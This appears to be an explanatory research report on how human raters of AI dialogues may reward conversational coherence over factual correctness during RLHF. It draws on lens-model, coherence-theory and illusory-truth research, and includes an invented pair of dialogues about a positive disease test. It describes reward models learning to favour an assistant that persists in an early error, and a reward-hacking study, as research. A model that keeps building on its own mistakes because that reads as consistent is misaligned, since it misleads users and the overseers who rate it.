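# Conversational Coherence as a Misleading Cue in Rating AI Dialogues

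## How AI dialogues are rated and what coherence means

Conversational coherence is the degree to which the turns of a dialogue fit together. A turn is one message from the user or the AI assistant, and a multi-turn dialogue has several from each. In a coherent dialogue, the turns stay on topic, follow from one another and do not contradict each other. Readers can see this from the transcript, but judging whether the assistant's claims are true is usually much harder because it requires checking information outside the transcript. AI developers use people's judgements of these dialogues to train the models that produce them. If raters reward coherence when they mean to reward accuracy, the trained model may end up better at being coherent than at being accurate.

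### From a choice to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes its simplest form in four steps. First, people rank a language model's outputs by some criterion. Second, where several people have ranked the same output, the developers combine their rankings. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score. Fourth, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A preference label is a record that a rater judged one output better than another.

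OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early large-scale case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, with each ranking yielding between six and 36 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs, so that the gap between two scores reflects the odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other. They then trained the language model against the reward model. Each training episode consisted of one prompt and one response, even though some of the prompts came from chats.

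The labelers in that project had mostly not written the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the user wanted. They put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

In this chain, only the rater can compare a response with anything outside the text, so a false claim lowers the response's standing only if the rater notices it and cares. Lambert adds, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the "chosen" response is often not correct in any absolute sense. It is better than the alternatives shown, but all of them may be wrong. In some fields, such as mathematics, developers can instead check the final answer by machine and label the correct response as preferred without human judgement. Coherence becomes a problem where no such check exists or nobody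 runs it.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), an early Anthropic paper, describes a study in which crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each of the model's turns, the worker picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They report that workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, which a single click would have revealed.

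Some raters are automated judges, which are language models that developers prompt to rate or compare responses in a person's place. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that 46% of those from 2025 used automated judges, while 43% used human evaluation. Those figures describe how researchers evaluate models. The balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert.

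### What each rating format puts in front of the rater

"Rating a dialogue" can mean several tasks, which differ in when the rater judges, how many models the rater judges at once, and whether the rater took part in the conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared five such tasks in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* and found that none was best in every setting.

In a per-turn format, the rater judges each response as it arrives. In the pairwise version, which Anthropic used, the rater sees the conversation so far and two candidates for the next message. Smith and colleagues asked their raters, "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" Small differences between the candidates stand out, but the rater cannot see how the conversation would continue after either one.

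In a per-dialogue format, the rater judges the whole conversation at the end. The main argument for this format is that the rater can notice repetition and contradiction across turns. Its drawback is that the rater must give a single verdict on a long exchange that may be good in one place and bad in another.

For either judgement, raters can score one model or compare two. A single-model rating is typically a score from 1 to 5, and raters differ in how they use such a scale. A pairwise choice avoids that problem but does not show whether either option was good.

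Raters also differ in whether they took part in the dialogue. A participant can ask a follow-up question, press a weak point or ask for a source, while an outside reader can only judge the finished transcript. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, built a method around outside readers. They showed each annotator two complete dialogues side by side, with the human partners' messages in grey, and asked for a choice between the other two speakers on questions such as "Which speaker is more knowledgeable?"

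Li and colleagues selected question wordings by how often annotators agreed, with about 20 annotations per wording on one hand-picked pair of dialogues. Agreement reached 100% for one version of the knowledge question, which is unsurprising because one speaker was a human and the other was a weak, repetitive model. This result shows only that annotators picked the same speaker. They could answer without checking any facts, and Li and colleagues warn that high agreement does not guarantee that people read a question as its writers meant it.

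Developers who want to train on multi-turn dialogues face the same choice between rating single turns and rating whole conversations. *InterMT* (2025), which deals with conversations that mix text and images, describes both options. One is to compare two next responses to the same conversation so far (a shared prefix), and the other is to compare two complete conversations that start from the same first question. Lambert writes that in practice raters normally give a preference only on the last response. Models trained on rewards for the next turn tend to improve that turn at the expense of the whole conversation, a known problem that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) takes as a starting point.

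### Coherence, fluency, correctness and apparent deepening

Researchers have used the words for these qualities loosely. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, cite a count of 165 papers on text generation that evaluated 204 dimensions of quality, which reduced to 71 distinct criteria. In chatbot research, Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, surveyed 105 papers and concluded that about half of those that reported "coherence" had measured something else, such as relevance to the previous message. They settled on defining "correctness" as conformity to the rules of grammar, although dictionaries define it as conformity to truth.

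So the terms need fixing before any evidence can bear on them.

Coherence is a relation between turns. Liang and Li distinguish local coherence, in which a response connects with its context, from global coherence, in which all the sentences form a logical order. In this report, coherence includes both, along with the absence of contradiction. It does not include agreement with facts outside the dialogue, although some definitions of "consistency" do.

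Fluency is how easily a person can read and process the wording of a text. Psychologists use a related term, processing fluency, which *Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines as the subjective experience of ease or effort in mental processing. Fluency and coherence can vary independently, so a fluent paragraph may have nothing to do with the question before it. Fluency also distinguishes good models from bad ones less than it once did. Yang and colleagues found that researchers now use it much less as a criterion in human evaluations of dialogue, probably because nearly all recent models write well, but still use coherence frequently.

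Correctness is whether the claims and conclusions are true, judged against something outside the dialogue, such as a calculation, a reference work or an experiment. A rater's score for correctness can differ from this because it records the rater's perception. In a position paper, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used rating scales of this kind to measure factual correctness and completeness. They argue that evaluators should measure style and substance separately, since people can confuse them. One of the test items that Bai and colleagues used explains the American presidential election in clear, orderly prose, but puts the number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250. The real figures are 538 and 270.

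Apparent deepening occurs only in longer exchanges, when later turns add detail, distinctions or technical terms without any new check of the claims they rest on. Genuine deepening can look much the same, but its later turns include something that could have shown the earlier ones to be wrong.

Standard questionnaires do little to separate coherence from truth. *FineD-Eval* (2022) describes two collections of human–chatbot dialogues in which judges rated eleven qualities, including coherence, consistency, topic depth, informativeness and error recovery, but not truth. The consistency question asks whether the system is "consistent in the information it provides", and the topic depth question asks whether it discusses topics in depth. Judges can answer both from the transcript alone, so a system that confidently develops an error at length can be rated well on both.

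### Two invented dialogues

Suppose, as an example of this conflict, that 1% of people have a disease. A test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and 9% of people who don't (its false positive rate). How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease?

Imagine 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 9%, or about 89, test positive as well. That makes 98 positive results, of which nine are real. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure:

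(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The answer is about 9%. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) explains the calculation using a mammography example with the same numbers.

Two example dialogues each have six turns, three from a user and three from an assistant. In both, the user has tested positive, mentions that the test catches 90% of cases, and asks how worried to be.

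In dialogue A, the assistant says that the chance of disease is 90%. When the user asks what to do, the assistant recommends seeing a specialist within the week and explains how doctors stage the disease. When the user asks about work, the assistant reasons from the same 90%, suggests arranging several months of leave, and compares the side effects of three treatments. Each answer follows from the one before and is more specific, but the assistant never revisits the 90% figure.

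Dialogue B is identical until the third answer, where the assistant says its earlier figure was wrong because it had confused the share of ill people who test positive with the share of people testing positive who are ill. It uses the prevalence and the false positive rate to get 9%, withdraws its earlier advice and recommends a second test before making any other plans.

Dialogue A is more coherent than Dialogue B but wrong throughout, while B contradicts itself before reaching the right answer. A rater couldn't find A's mistake from the transcript alone, because neither the prevalence nor the false positive rate appears in it. The rater would have to know both figures or look them up, and then do the calculation.

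Raters could easily fail to do so. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports that when he and Ulrich Hoffrage asked German doctors how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive screening mammogram, the most common answer was 90%. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 final-year medical students a problem of the same form about poisonous mushrooms, and only about a third solved it when the figures were given as probabilities.

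A's behaviour is plausible. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations in which users revealed what they wanted bit by bit. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when a single request specified everything. Models made assumptions early, relied on them too heavily and did not recover when they went wrong. The study measured the performance of 2025 models, not how people rated them. The problem is still current, however. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews several further studies and concludes that models may rely too much on their own earlier mistakes.

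What a rater of A and B would have to judge depends on the rating format. An outside reader with both transcripts would see one assistant that kept its position and another that took back its advice. On the questionnaire, A would score well on consistency and topic depth. B would score lower on consistency but could regain some credit for error recovery, while A has no visible error to recover from. In the per-turn format, the rater sees the first five turns, including the 90% figure, and must choose between a third answer that fits them and one that contradicts them. The rater may also have chosen the earlier answers.

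A rater who chooses A's answer is not necessarily careless. An assistant that reverses itself for no good reason is a poor adviser, and a rater who cannot follow the arithmetic cannot tell whether a reversal is justified. That rater has to rely on a cue, a visible feature used in place of something hard to see. The harm a cue does depends on its validity, which is how well it predicts correctness, and its weight, which is how strongly it affects the rater's judgement when correctness is held fixed. A highly valid cue may deserve a lot of weight, but any cue will mislead if it gets more weight than its validity warrants.

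A single label would hardly change a model, but many labels that lean the same way would. If raters tend to prefer A, the reward model learns to score continuing an error above correcting it, and the language model learns to produce what scores well. If they tend to prefer B, training rewards the assistant for rechecking its own claims.

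## When coherence is evidence that an answer is correct

A rater who cannot check an assistant's claims has some reason to consider whether they fit together. People judge witnesses and mechanics the same way, and a story that keeps changing is often false. How well this works for AI dialogues depends on how closely coherence tracks correctness (its validity) and how much raters rely on it (its weight). Psychologists have a standard model for measuring the two separately.

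### The lens model

Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to study perception, building on an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that people often have to judge something they cannot observe directly, called the criterion, from cues that are imperfectly related to it. The cues stand between the criterion and the judgement like a lens. A cue's validity is how strongly it is related to the criterion, and its weight is how strongly it is related to the judgement. The correlation between judgement and criterion is called achievement.

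Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists in 1955. Ten of them estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47.

For a rated dialogue, the criterion is correctness, the judgement is the rating, and coherence is one cue among many. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the two sides as a pair of regressions on the same cues:

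judgement = b₁ × cue₁ + b₂ × cue₂ + … + error

criterion = a₁ × cue₁ + a₂ × cue₂ + … + error

The b's describe the judge and the a's describe the world. Achievement, r, then breaks down as follows:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

G, the matching index, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the criterion, and Rₛ measures how consistently the judge applies the weights. C is the correlation between the two error terms. When C is zero, the second term of the equation is also zero, and the judgements of a judge whose weights are unrelated to the validities don't correlate with the criterion, however consistent they are.

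People usually do better than that. Across 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average achievement of 0.55 and an average G of 0.81. But G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and only 0.71 in tasks with more, and a long dialogue has far more than three.

The weight a judge gives a cue can also differ greatly from the cue's validity. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the lens model to language models working as automated judges. One task was to tell whether reviews were truthful. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue had a correlation of 0.03 with the truth. They ignored the use of first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue, which had a correlation of −0.33. In another task, the models had to recognise AI-written messages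 in short chats. For most of the post-trained models, G was negative, between −0.49 and −0.61, which means they used the cues in the wrong direction. The reviews were single texts with no turns to cohere, but detail is also much of what makes a dialogue seem to deepen.

How well coherence predicts correctness depends on which dialogues are being rated, so it is easy to misjudge. When a rater compares a weak model that loses track of the conversation with a strong one that doesn't, the more coherent dialogues will tend to come from the strong model, which is probably also right more often. When all the dialogues come from one strong model, nearly all of them are coherent, and coherence may predict very little. A rater who learned to rely on coherence in the first case will give it too much weight in the second.

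### What a contradiction proves

A rater who finds a real contradiction knows, without checking anything outside the transcript, that the dialogue contains at least one error, because contradictory statements cannot both be true. But a consistent dialogue can still contain errors. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives the example of a well-composed novel, which is usually untrue and may still be far more coherent than reality.

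However, when the assistant in dialogue B replaces 90% with 9%, the contradiction alone does not show which figure is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes incoherence among a person's beliefs as often a good reason to think about revising them. Similarly, a contradiction seems to give raters a reason to investigate. A rater who marks down the later answer because it conflicts with the earlier one is assuming that the earlier one was right.

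A rater can also see a contradiction where there is none. In the disease example, "90% of ill people test positive" and "9% of people who test positive are ill" are both true, but they look contradictory to someone who misses the difference. An assistant can also avoid contradicting itself by never reopening a question, so the absence of contradictions is stronger evidence that its answers are correct if it had some chance of contradicting itself.

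### Why agreement needs independent sources

Philosophers have used probability theory to work out when agreement makes claims more likely to be true. They use "coherence" to mean agreement or mutual support between claims. This is close to the consistency a rater looks for across turns and has little to do with staying on topic.

The usual starting point is an example from C. I. Lewis in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. None of them deserves much trust alone, but a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so they would be very unlikely to all tell the same false one. The argument fails if the witnesses have, in Lewis's words, "fudged their stories into agreement".

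Olsson turns this into two conditions. The first is that the reports must be at least partly independent. Two reports are fully independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one does not change the probability of the other. Independent witnesses still tend to agree, because they are responding to the same fact rather than to each other. Agreement is weaker evidence when the reports are partly dependent, and it adds nothing when one depends entirely on the other.

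Second, each source must be partly reliable, so that its report makes the claim somewhat more probable without settling it. Laurence BonJour had argued that independence alone was enough, and that agreement could make reports credible even if none had any credibility on its own. But Olsson proves that, under this definition of independence, if no single report changes the probability of the claim, all of them together don't change it either.

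The same reasoning gives a way to calculate what agreement is worth. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, measure a source by the ratio x, its chance of reporting a claim when the claim is false divided by its chance of reporting it when true. If the claim had a probability p of being true beforehand, then after the report it has the probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × x)

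Suppose there is a 70% chance that an assistant's first answer is right. The user then asks an independent source, which agrees with the answer with probability 0.7 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. Agreement raises the 70% to

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.49 / 0.52 ≈ 94%

Now suppose that the user just continues the conversation, and the assistant's next turn agrees with its first. A model generates each turn from the text of the earlier ones, including its own answer, so it is likely to stand by that answer whether or not it is right. If the probabilities of agreement are 0.97 for a right answer and 0.95 for a wrong one, the result is

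(0.7 × 0.97) / (0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.679 / 0.964 ≈ 70%

The rater has learned almost nothing, and more turns hardly help. Even if each turn counted as new evidence of the same strength, which overstates their value, ten agreeing turns would raise the figure only to about 74%. It would take 94 to match one agreement from the independent source. Bovens and Hartmann point out more generally that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source.

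All these probabilities are invented, and changing them shows what the result depends on.

| Who gives the second answer | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Chance the first is right after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source | 0.70 | 0.10 | 94% | 44% |
| Same model, continuing | 0.97 | 0.95 | 70% | 58% |
| Independent source, common mistake | 0.70 | 0.40 | 80% | 54% |
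| Same model, after a real check | 0.97 | 0.50 | 82% | 12% |

The second row shows the asymmetry between consistency and contradiction. When the model's answers agree, the probability that the first answer is correct barely changes, but in the rare cases when they disagree, it falls by about 12 percentage points.

The third row covers errors that many people make. Lewis's argument relies on there being many false stories to choose from, but some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Two doctors who have never met could both say that a positive mammogram means a 90% chance of cancer, which was the most common answer in Gigerenzer's study. Similarly, a second AI model may repeat the first one's mistake if both learned it from similar text.

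In the last row, the model does something that could expose an error, such as running the calculation or looking up the prevalence. It catches half of its wrong answers and rarely abandons a right one, so agreement is now some evidence that the first answer was correct, and a reversal is strong evidence that it was wrong. Agreement provides this evidence when the conversation genuinely deepens, but not when it only appears to.

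Most of the evidence on how far real models depart from independence comes from separate answers to single questions. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on their early assumptions in a dialogue, but models can also repeat an error when they cannot see their earlier answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines self-consistent errors as cases where a model answers a question wrongly and then gives the same wrong answer in all 15 further attempts, each sampled separately with some randomness. Successive turns in a dialogue are even less independent, because the model can see its earlier answers.

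Greater consistency may even be a bad sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares how consistently models apply a concept across related prompts with how vulnerable they are to a set of known medical mistakes. Across 440 model-concept pairs, among models with equal benchmark performance, the more consistent ones tended to be more vulnerable. This link held only between models, and a single model's consistency on a concept did not predict where it was more vulnerable.

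Even when sources are independent and reliable, the more coherent of two sets of claims isn't always the more probable. Bovens and Hartmann prove this with two sets of three claims, each claim from its own source. Each set starts with a 5% chance that all its claims are true. If the sources' reliability is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, their reports raise that chance to 61% for the first set and 65% for the second. If it is 0.5, the chances rise to 17% and 15%. So whichever set is considered more coherent, it is the less probable one at one of these two levels of reliability.

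This result rules out a general law, but coherence could still be a useful rule of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, for almost all the established measures of coherence. Some philosophers also question the definition of independence that the proofs use, or what the proofs hold fixed. A rater does not need to settle that dispute, because successive turns from one model are not independent reports.

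### Coherence and success in dialogues that can be checked

Researchers can directly measure how well coherence indicates a correct answer when a dialogue has a checkable outcome. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides such a test with five cooperative games in which two players each hold private information and must talk to solve a problem. In the chess game, each player sees a board from the same match, and they must work out which position came first. In another game, they answer a question about two images, one visible to each player. In two more, one player describes a picture and the other picks it out from a set of photographs or geometric shapes. In the last, the players search two databases for the one person listed in both.

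A program checks each answer, so nobody has to rate the dialogue. Eisenstein and colleagues gave each player 128 tokens (words or parts of words), divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. They ran 1,000 examples of each game with five models, the strongest being Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini models played both with and without "thinking", which is private reasoning before each message. As the number of turns increased, success mostly stayed flat, but it fell in the two picture-selection games, largely because the players stopped too early. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends. In principle, more turns should never lower success, since the players could spread the same message over them.

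The coherence measure comes from centering theory, a linguistic account of how neighbouring utterances keep to the same subject. Software identifies the people and things mentioned in each turn and classifies every step to the next turn. Keeping the same subject in the most prominent position scores 3, an abrupt change of subject scores 0, and two intermediate kinds of step score 2 and 1. The dialogue's score is the average. (An appendix gives a different weighting with a minimum of 1, but some of the published scores are near zero, so they must come from this one.)

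Eisenstein and colleagues took their human data from recordings of an earlier study of the photograph game. Human pairs succeeded 86–91% of the time, more often than any of the models, and their average coherence score of 0.86 was higher than that of every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking. This seems to favour coherence, but only as a rough comparison, because the humans spoke instead of typing, had no limit on words or turns, had to reject 12 wrong pictures instead of choosing from six, and could not answer that none matched. Their coherence score was also low in absolute terms, since the maximum was 3.

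Higher coherence accompanied greater success in some comparisons of the models but not in others. With thinking off, the more effective models generally produced more coherent dialogues. Turning thinking on significantly reduced coherence but improved success in some of the games. The contrast was clearest in chess, where Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking received the study's highest coherence score, 2.41, in eight-turn games. With thinking, it was less coherent but did better at the game, finding the right answer in 91.4% of the eight-turn dialogues.

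In the database game, a conversation can be coherent even when the players make no progress. The Gemini models' coherence scores peaked near 2.20, partly because one player would ask about a person and the other would repeat the question's wording in the reply. The players were often guessing. With 16 turns, a program that proposed a random person each time did better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

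In these games, greater coherence therefore tends to go with more correct answers when the choice is between models that do not think, but it can go with fewer when the choice is between thinking and not thinking. A rater who does not know how a dialogue was produced cannot tell which case applies. These comparisons are of averages, though, so they do not show whether the more coherent of two responses from the same model is more often right, which is what a rater choosing between them needs to know.

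The score also measures only local coherence. In one chess dialogue, a player apologised for misspeaking and immediately repeated the same claim. A human reader might well call this incoherent, but it keeps to the same subject. No people rated the games, so the games provide no evidence of how much weight raters give coherence as a cue.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Ratings of ordinary dialogues are not enough to measure how much weight raters give to coherence. If coherent dialogues are more often correct, raters may prefer them because they notice the correctness. Separating the two effects requires dialogues in which coherence and correctness vary independently.

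An experimenter could take questions with known answers, like the one about the positive test, and write four versions of a dialogue about each. The final answer would be correct in two versions and wrong in two, and each pair would have one coherent dialogue and one disrupted one. The disruption must not change the evidence for the answer, so the experimenter could reorder turns or add an irrelevant one. The experimenter should test contradictions about the answer in a separate condition, because they are evidence of an error and raters would be right to react to them.

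Each set of four would exist at several lengths, say two, six and twelve turns, because length may itself be a cue. In one dataset that *Confirmation bias* (2025) analyses, people answered multiple-choice questions with a model's help. Those who got the answer right had used 3.61 turns on average, and those who got it wrong had used 5.80. Perhaps people talked for longer when the question was hard, or perhaps the longer conversations misled them. A reading-comprehension task showed no such relation between turns and accuracy. The experimenter could also borrow the fixed word budget from MT-PingEval, so that a longer dialogue has more turns but no more text.

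Each rater would see only one version of a question, without access to the answer, and estimate the probability that the final answer is correct. The experimenter would then fit this regression:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × correct + b₂ × coherent + b₃ × (correct × coherent) + b₄ × turns + b₅ × (coherent × turns) + b₆ × (correct × turns) + error

"Correct" and "coherent" take the values +½ and −½, and "turns" is the dialogue's length minus the average length. The error term would account for some raters being more generous and some questions being harder. The coefficient b₁ is the raters' sensitivity to correctness, and b₂ is the weight of coherence, meaning the percentage points it adds to the rating of a dialogue of average length when correctness is held fixed. A negative b₃ would mean that coherence helps wrong answers more than right ones, and a positive b₅ would mean that the weight of coherence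 grows as dialogues get longer.

The experiment cannot measure validity, because the experimenter has deliberately made coherence and correctness unrelated. Measuring validity requires running the lens model's second regression on a sample of natural dialogues with checked answers. Suppose that 74% of the coherent dialogues and 66% of the disrupted ones were correct. A rater with no other information would be right to add eight points for coherence. If b₂ were 20, raters would be adding 12 points too many. The comparison is fair only if "coherent" means the same thing in both samples and the regressions include the other cues that tend to accompany it, such as technical detail.

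Preference labels would also be worth collecting, because a rater may suspect that an answer is wrong and still choose the conversation that reads better.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) comes closest. It used three topics with different stakes, and varied whether a chatbot's answer was correct and which indicators of its factuality appeared on the screen. Different groups of participants saw different combinations, then judged how accurate the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot. Each participant saw only one question and one response, so there was no sequence of turns to disrupt.

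## Why coherent and detailed talk seems true

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide to how much weight raters give coherence is several decades of psychological research on why people believe what they read. Participants in these studies judged single statements, headlines, short explanations or summaries of trial evidence. None rated a long dialogue with an AI, so everything below about people who do is a prediction.

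To make the predictions concrete, suppose dialogue A has ten turns, five from each side, and all five answers are based on the same wrong figure of 90%. Dialogue B is identical until its fifth answer, which corrects the figure to 9%.

### Ease of reading

People rarely check a claim from scratch. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) lists five questions they tend to ask instead: whether the claim fits their other beliefs, whether it is internally consistent, whether its source is credible, whether other people believe it, and whether there is evidence for it. They can answer each question by thinking it through or by noticing how easy the claim is to process. Relying on ease has some validity, because claims that meet these criteria tend to be easier to process. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*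 similarly notes that a coherent and valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But people notice the ease more readily than its cause, so they can mistake ease from an irrelevant source for a sign of truth.

Reber and Schwarz (1999) demonstrated this with coloured text in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in clear colours such as blue and red, and others were in pale ones such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the pale statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones significantly more often.

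The effect of colour contrast was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. When they combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. The effect can also reverse. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) found that people rated harder-to-read statements as truer when they had their full attention free and were told to judge carefully.

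Colour matters here only because other kinds of ease may work the same way. In a widely cited review, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*, Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) argued that many kinds of ease, from legible print to pronounceable names and simple wording, affect judgements similarly because they all produce the same feeling. If so, the ease of following a coherent dialogue should also make it seem truer. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, people read sets of three words while sensors recorded their facial muscles. When the words belonged together, the smiling muscle became more active and the frowning muscle relaxed, as did a forehead muscle whose relaxation indicates familiarity. So people seem to get a faint pleasant feeling from things that fit together, but the experiment did not test whether that feeling makes them believe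 anything.

For the ten-turn dialogue, this predicts that raters will find the content slightly more credible in a coherent order than in a scrambled one, and that the difference will shrink or disappear when they have the time and instructions to be careful. How easy the wording is to read should matter less, since nearly all recent models write fluently and differ little in this respect.

### Repetition

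Later turns in a dialogue often restate earlier ones, and people tend to believe a statement more when they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the first experiment on it. In three sessions, two weeks apart, students rated how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false. Some statements recurred in every session. Ratings rose for the recurring statements, both true and false, and stayed the same for the others.

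The effect of repetition has held up much better than the effect of colour. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with null results were missing from the literature, and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for this. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement will be rated higher than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

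An assistant seldom repeats itself word for word, but paraphrasing a claim can also make people more likely to believe it. Pillai and Fazio tested this in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*. In their first experiment, 262 people read news headlines and rated how interesting they were. Some headlines appeared three times in the same words, while others appeared in three versions from different news outlets. The participants then rated the truth of these stories and of new ones. Both kinds of repetition raised belief by a similar amount, although Pillai and Fazio had expected exact repetition to have a larger effect.

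Their second experiment compared headlines that one social media user had shared several times with headlines that several users had shared once each, and again found no difference. Three sources, like independent witnesses, can be much better evidence than one source three times over, but these readers did not treat them differently. The repeated headlines were scattered among many others, though, so readers would have had to remember who had posted what. Pillai and Fazio note that people do respond to consensus when they can see it all at once. A rater with a transcript can see that every answer comes from the same assistant, and might discount the repetition for that reason.

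Belief also keeps rising as a statement is repeated more often. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found the largest increase in belief at the second encounter. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found the effect of repetition immediately after the first reading, as well as a day, a week and a month later. *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) found that repetition also makes people more confident in their judgements of truth, whether or not the statements are true.

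In dialogue A, the rater meets the 90% figure in five answers. In dialogue B, the rater meets it in four, followed by one answer with 9%. The prediction is that the correct figure will seem less credible simply because it is new. Three things could limit this:

- If both candidates restate the same error equally often, repetition gives neither an advantage.
- The user's own turns may add less than the assistant's. A user who asks "So it's really 90%?" is repeating the figure as a question, and Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, found that reading claims as questions reduces the effect without cancelling it.
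- Restatements may have to agree in meaning. Ye and colleagues describe a theory on which repetition works by strengthening consistent links between ideas in memory, so that the same terms in contradictory combinations gain nothing.

### Conditions that weaken the effect of repetition

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found that repeating falsehoods made them seem truer even to participants who showed in a later test that they knew the right answer. It concluded that people sometimes rely on how easy a statement is to process, even when they have the relevant knowledge.

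*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that explanation. Its reanalysis of seven earlier data sets found that the data fit equally well with a model in which people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease only when that knowledge fails. Two new experiments favoured the knowledge-first model. Repetition still had an effect on blatantly implausible falsehoods, but a smaller one than on plausible ones (0.17 standard deviations against 0.25). Knowledge therefore seems to offer partial protection, and more when the falsehood is obvious, which the 90% answer is not to most people.

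What people do when they first read a claim makes a larger difference. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) asked some participants to rate statements for interest and others to rate them for truth. Everyone then judged the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The second experiment used 99 students and two kinds of falsehood. Some contradicted facts that many people know, such as that the cheetah is the fastest land animal, and others contradicted facts that hardly anyone knows. The table gives the share of falsehoods that the students judged true at the end.

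| First task | Fact that the falsehood contradicts | Repeated | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | Well known | 56% | 46% |
| Rate interest | Obscure | 67% | 55% |
| Rate truth | Well known | 43% | 46% |
| Rate truth | Obscure | 56% | 51% |

Rating truth first removed the effect for well-known facts but only reduced it for obscure ones. The difference between the two kinds of fact was not statistically significant in this experiment, but it was in the next, where Brashier and colleagues tested what each student knew, and again when they added a two-day delay. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) found a similar reduction for news headlines with 575 people. Across the literature, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.10 standard deviations when people judged truth at first reading, 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, and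 0.47 when they only read.

The rating format should therefore affect how much repetition sways a rater. A rater who must say after each answer whether it is accurate is in the position of the students who rated truth first. A rater who picks the more helpful answer, or the one they would prefer in a long conversation, is closer to the students who rated interest, so repetition should sway that rater more. Even asking about accuracy should do little to help a rater who doesn't know how common the disease is, because they have nothing to check the 90% against.

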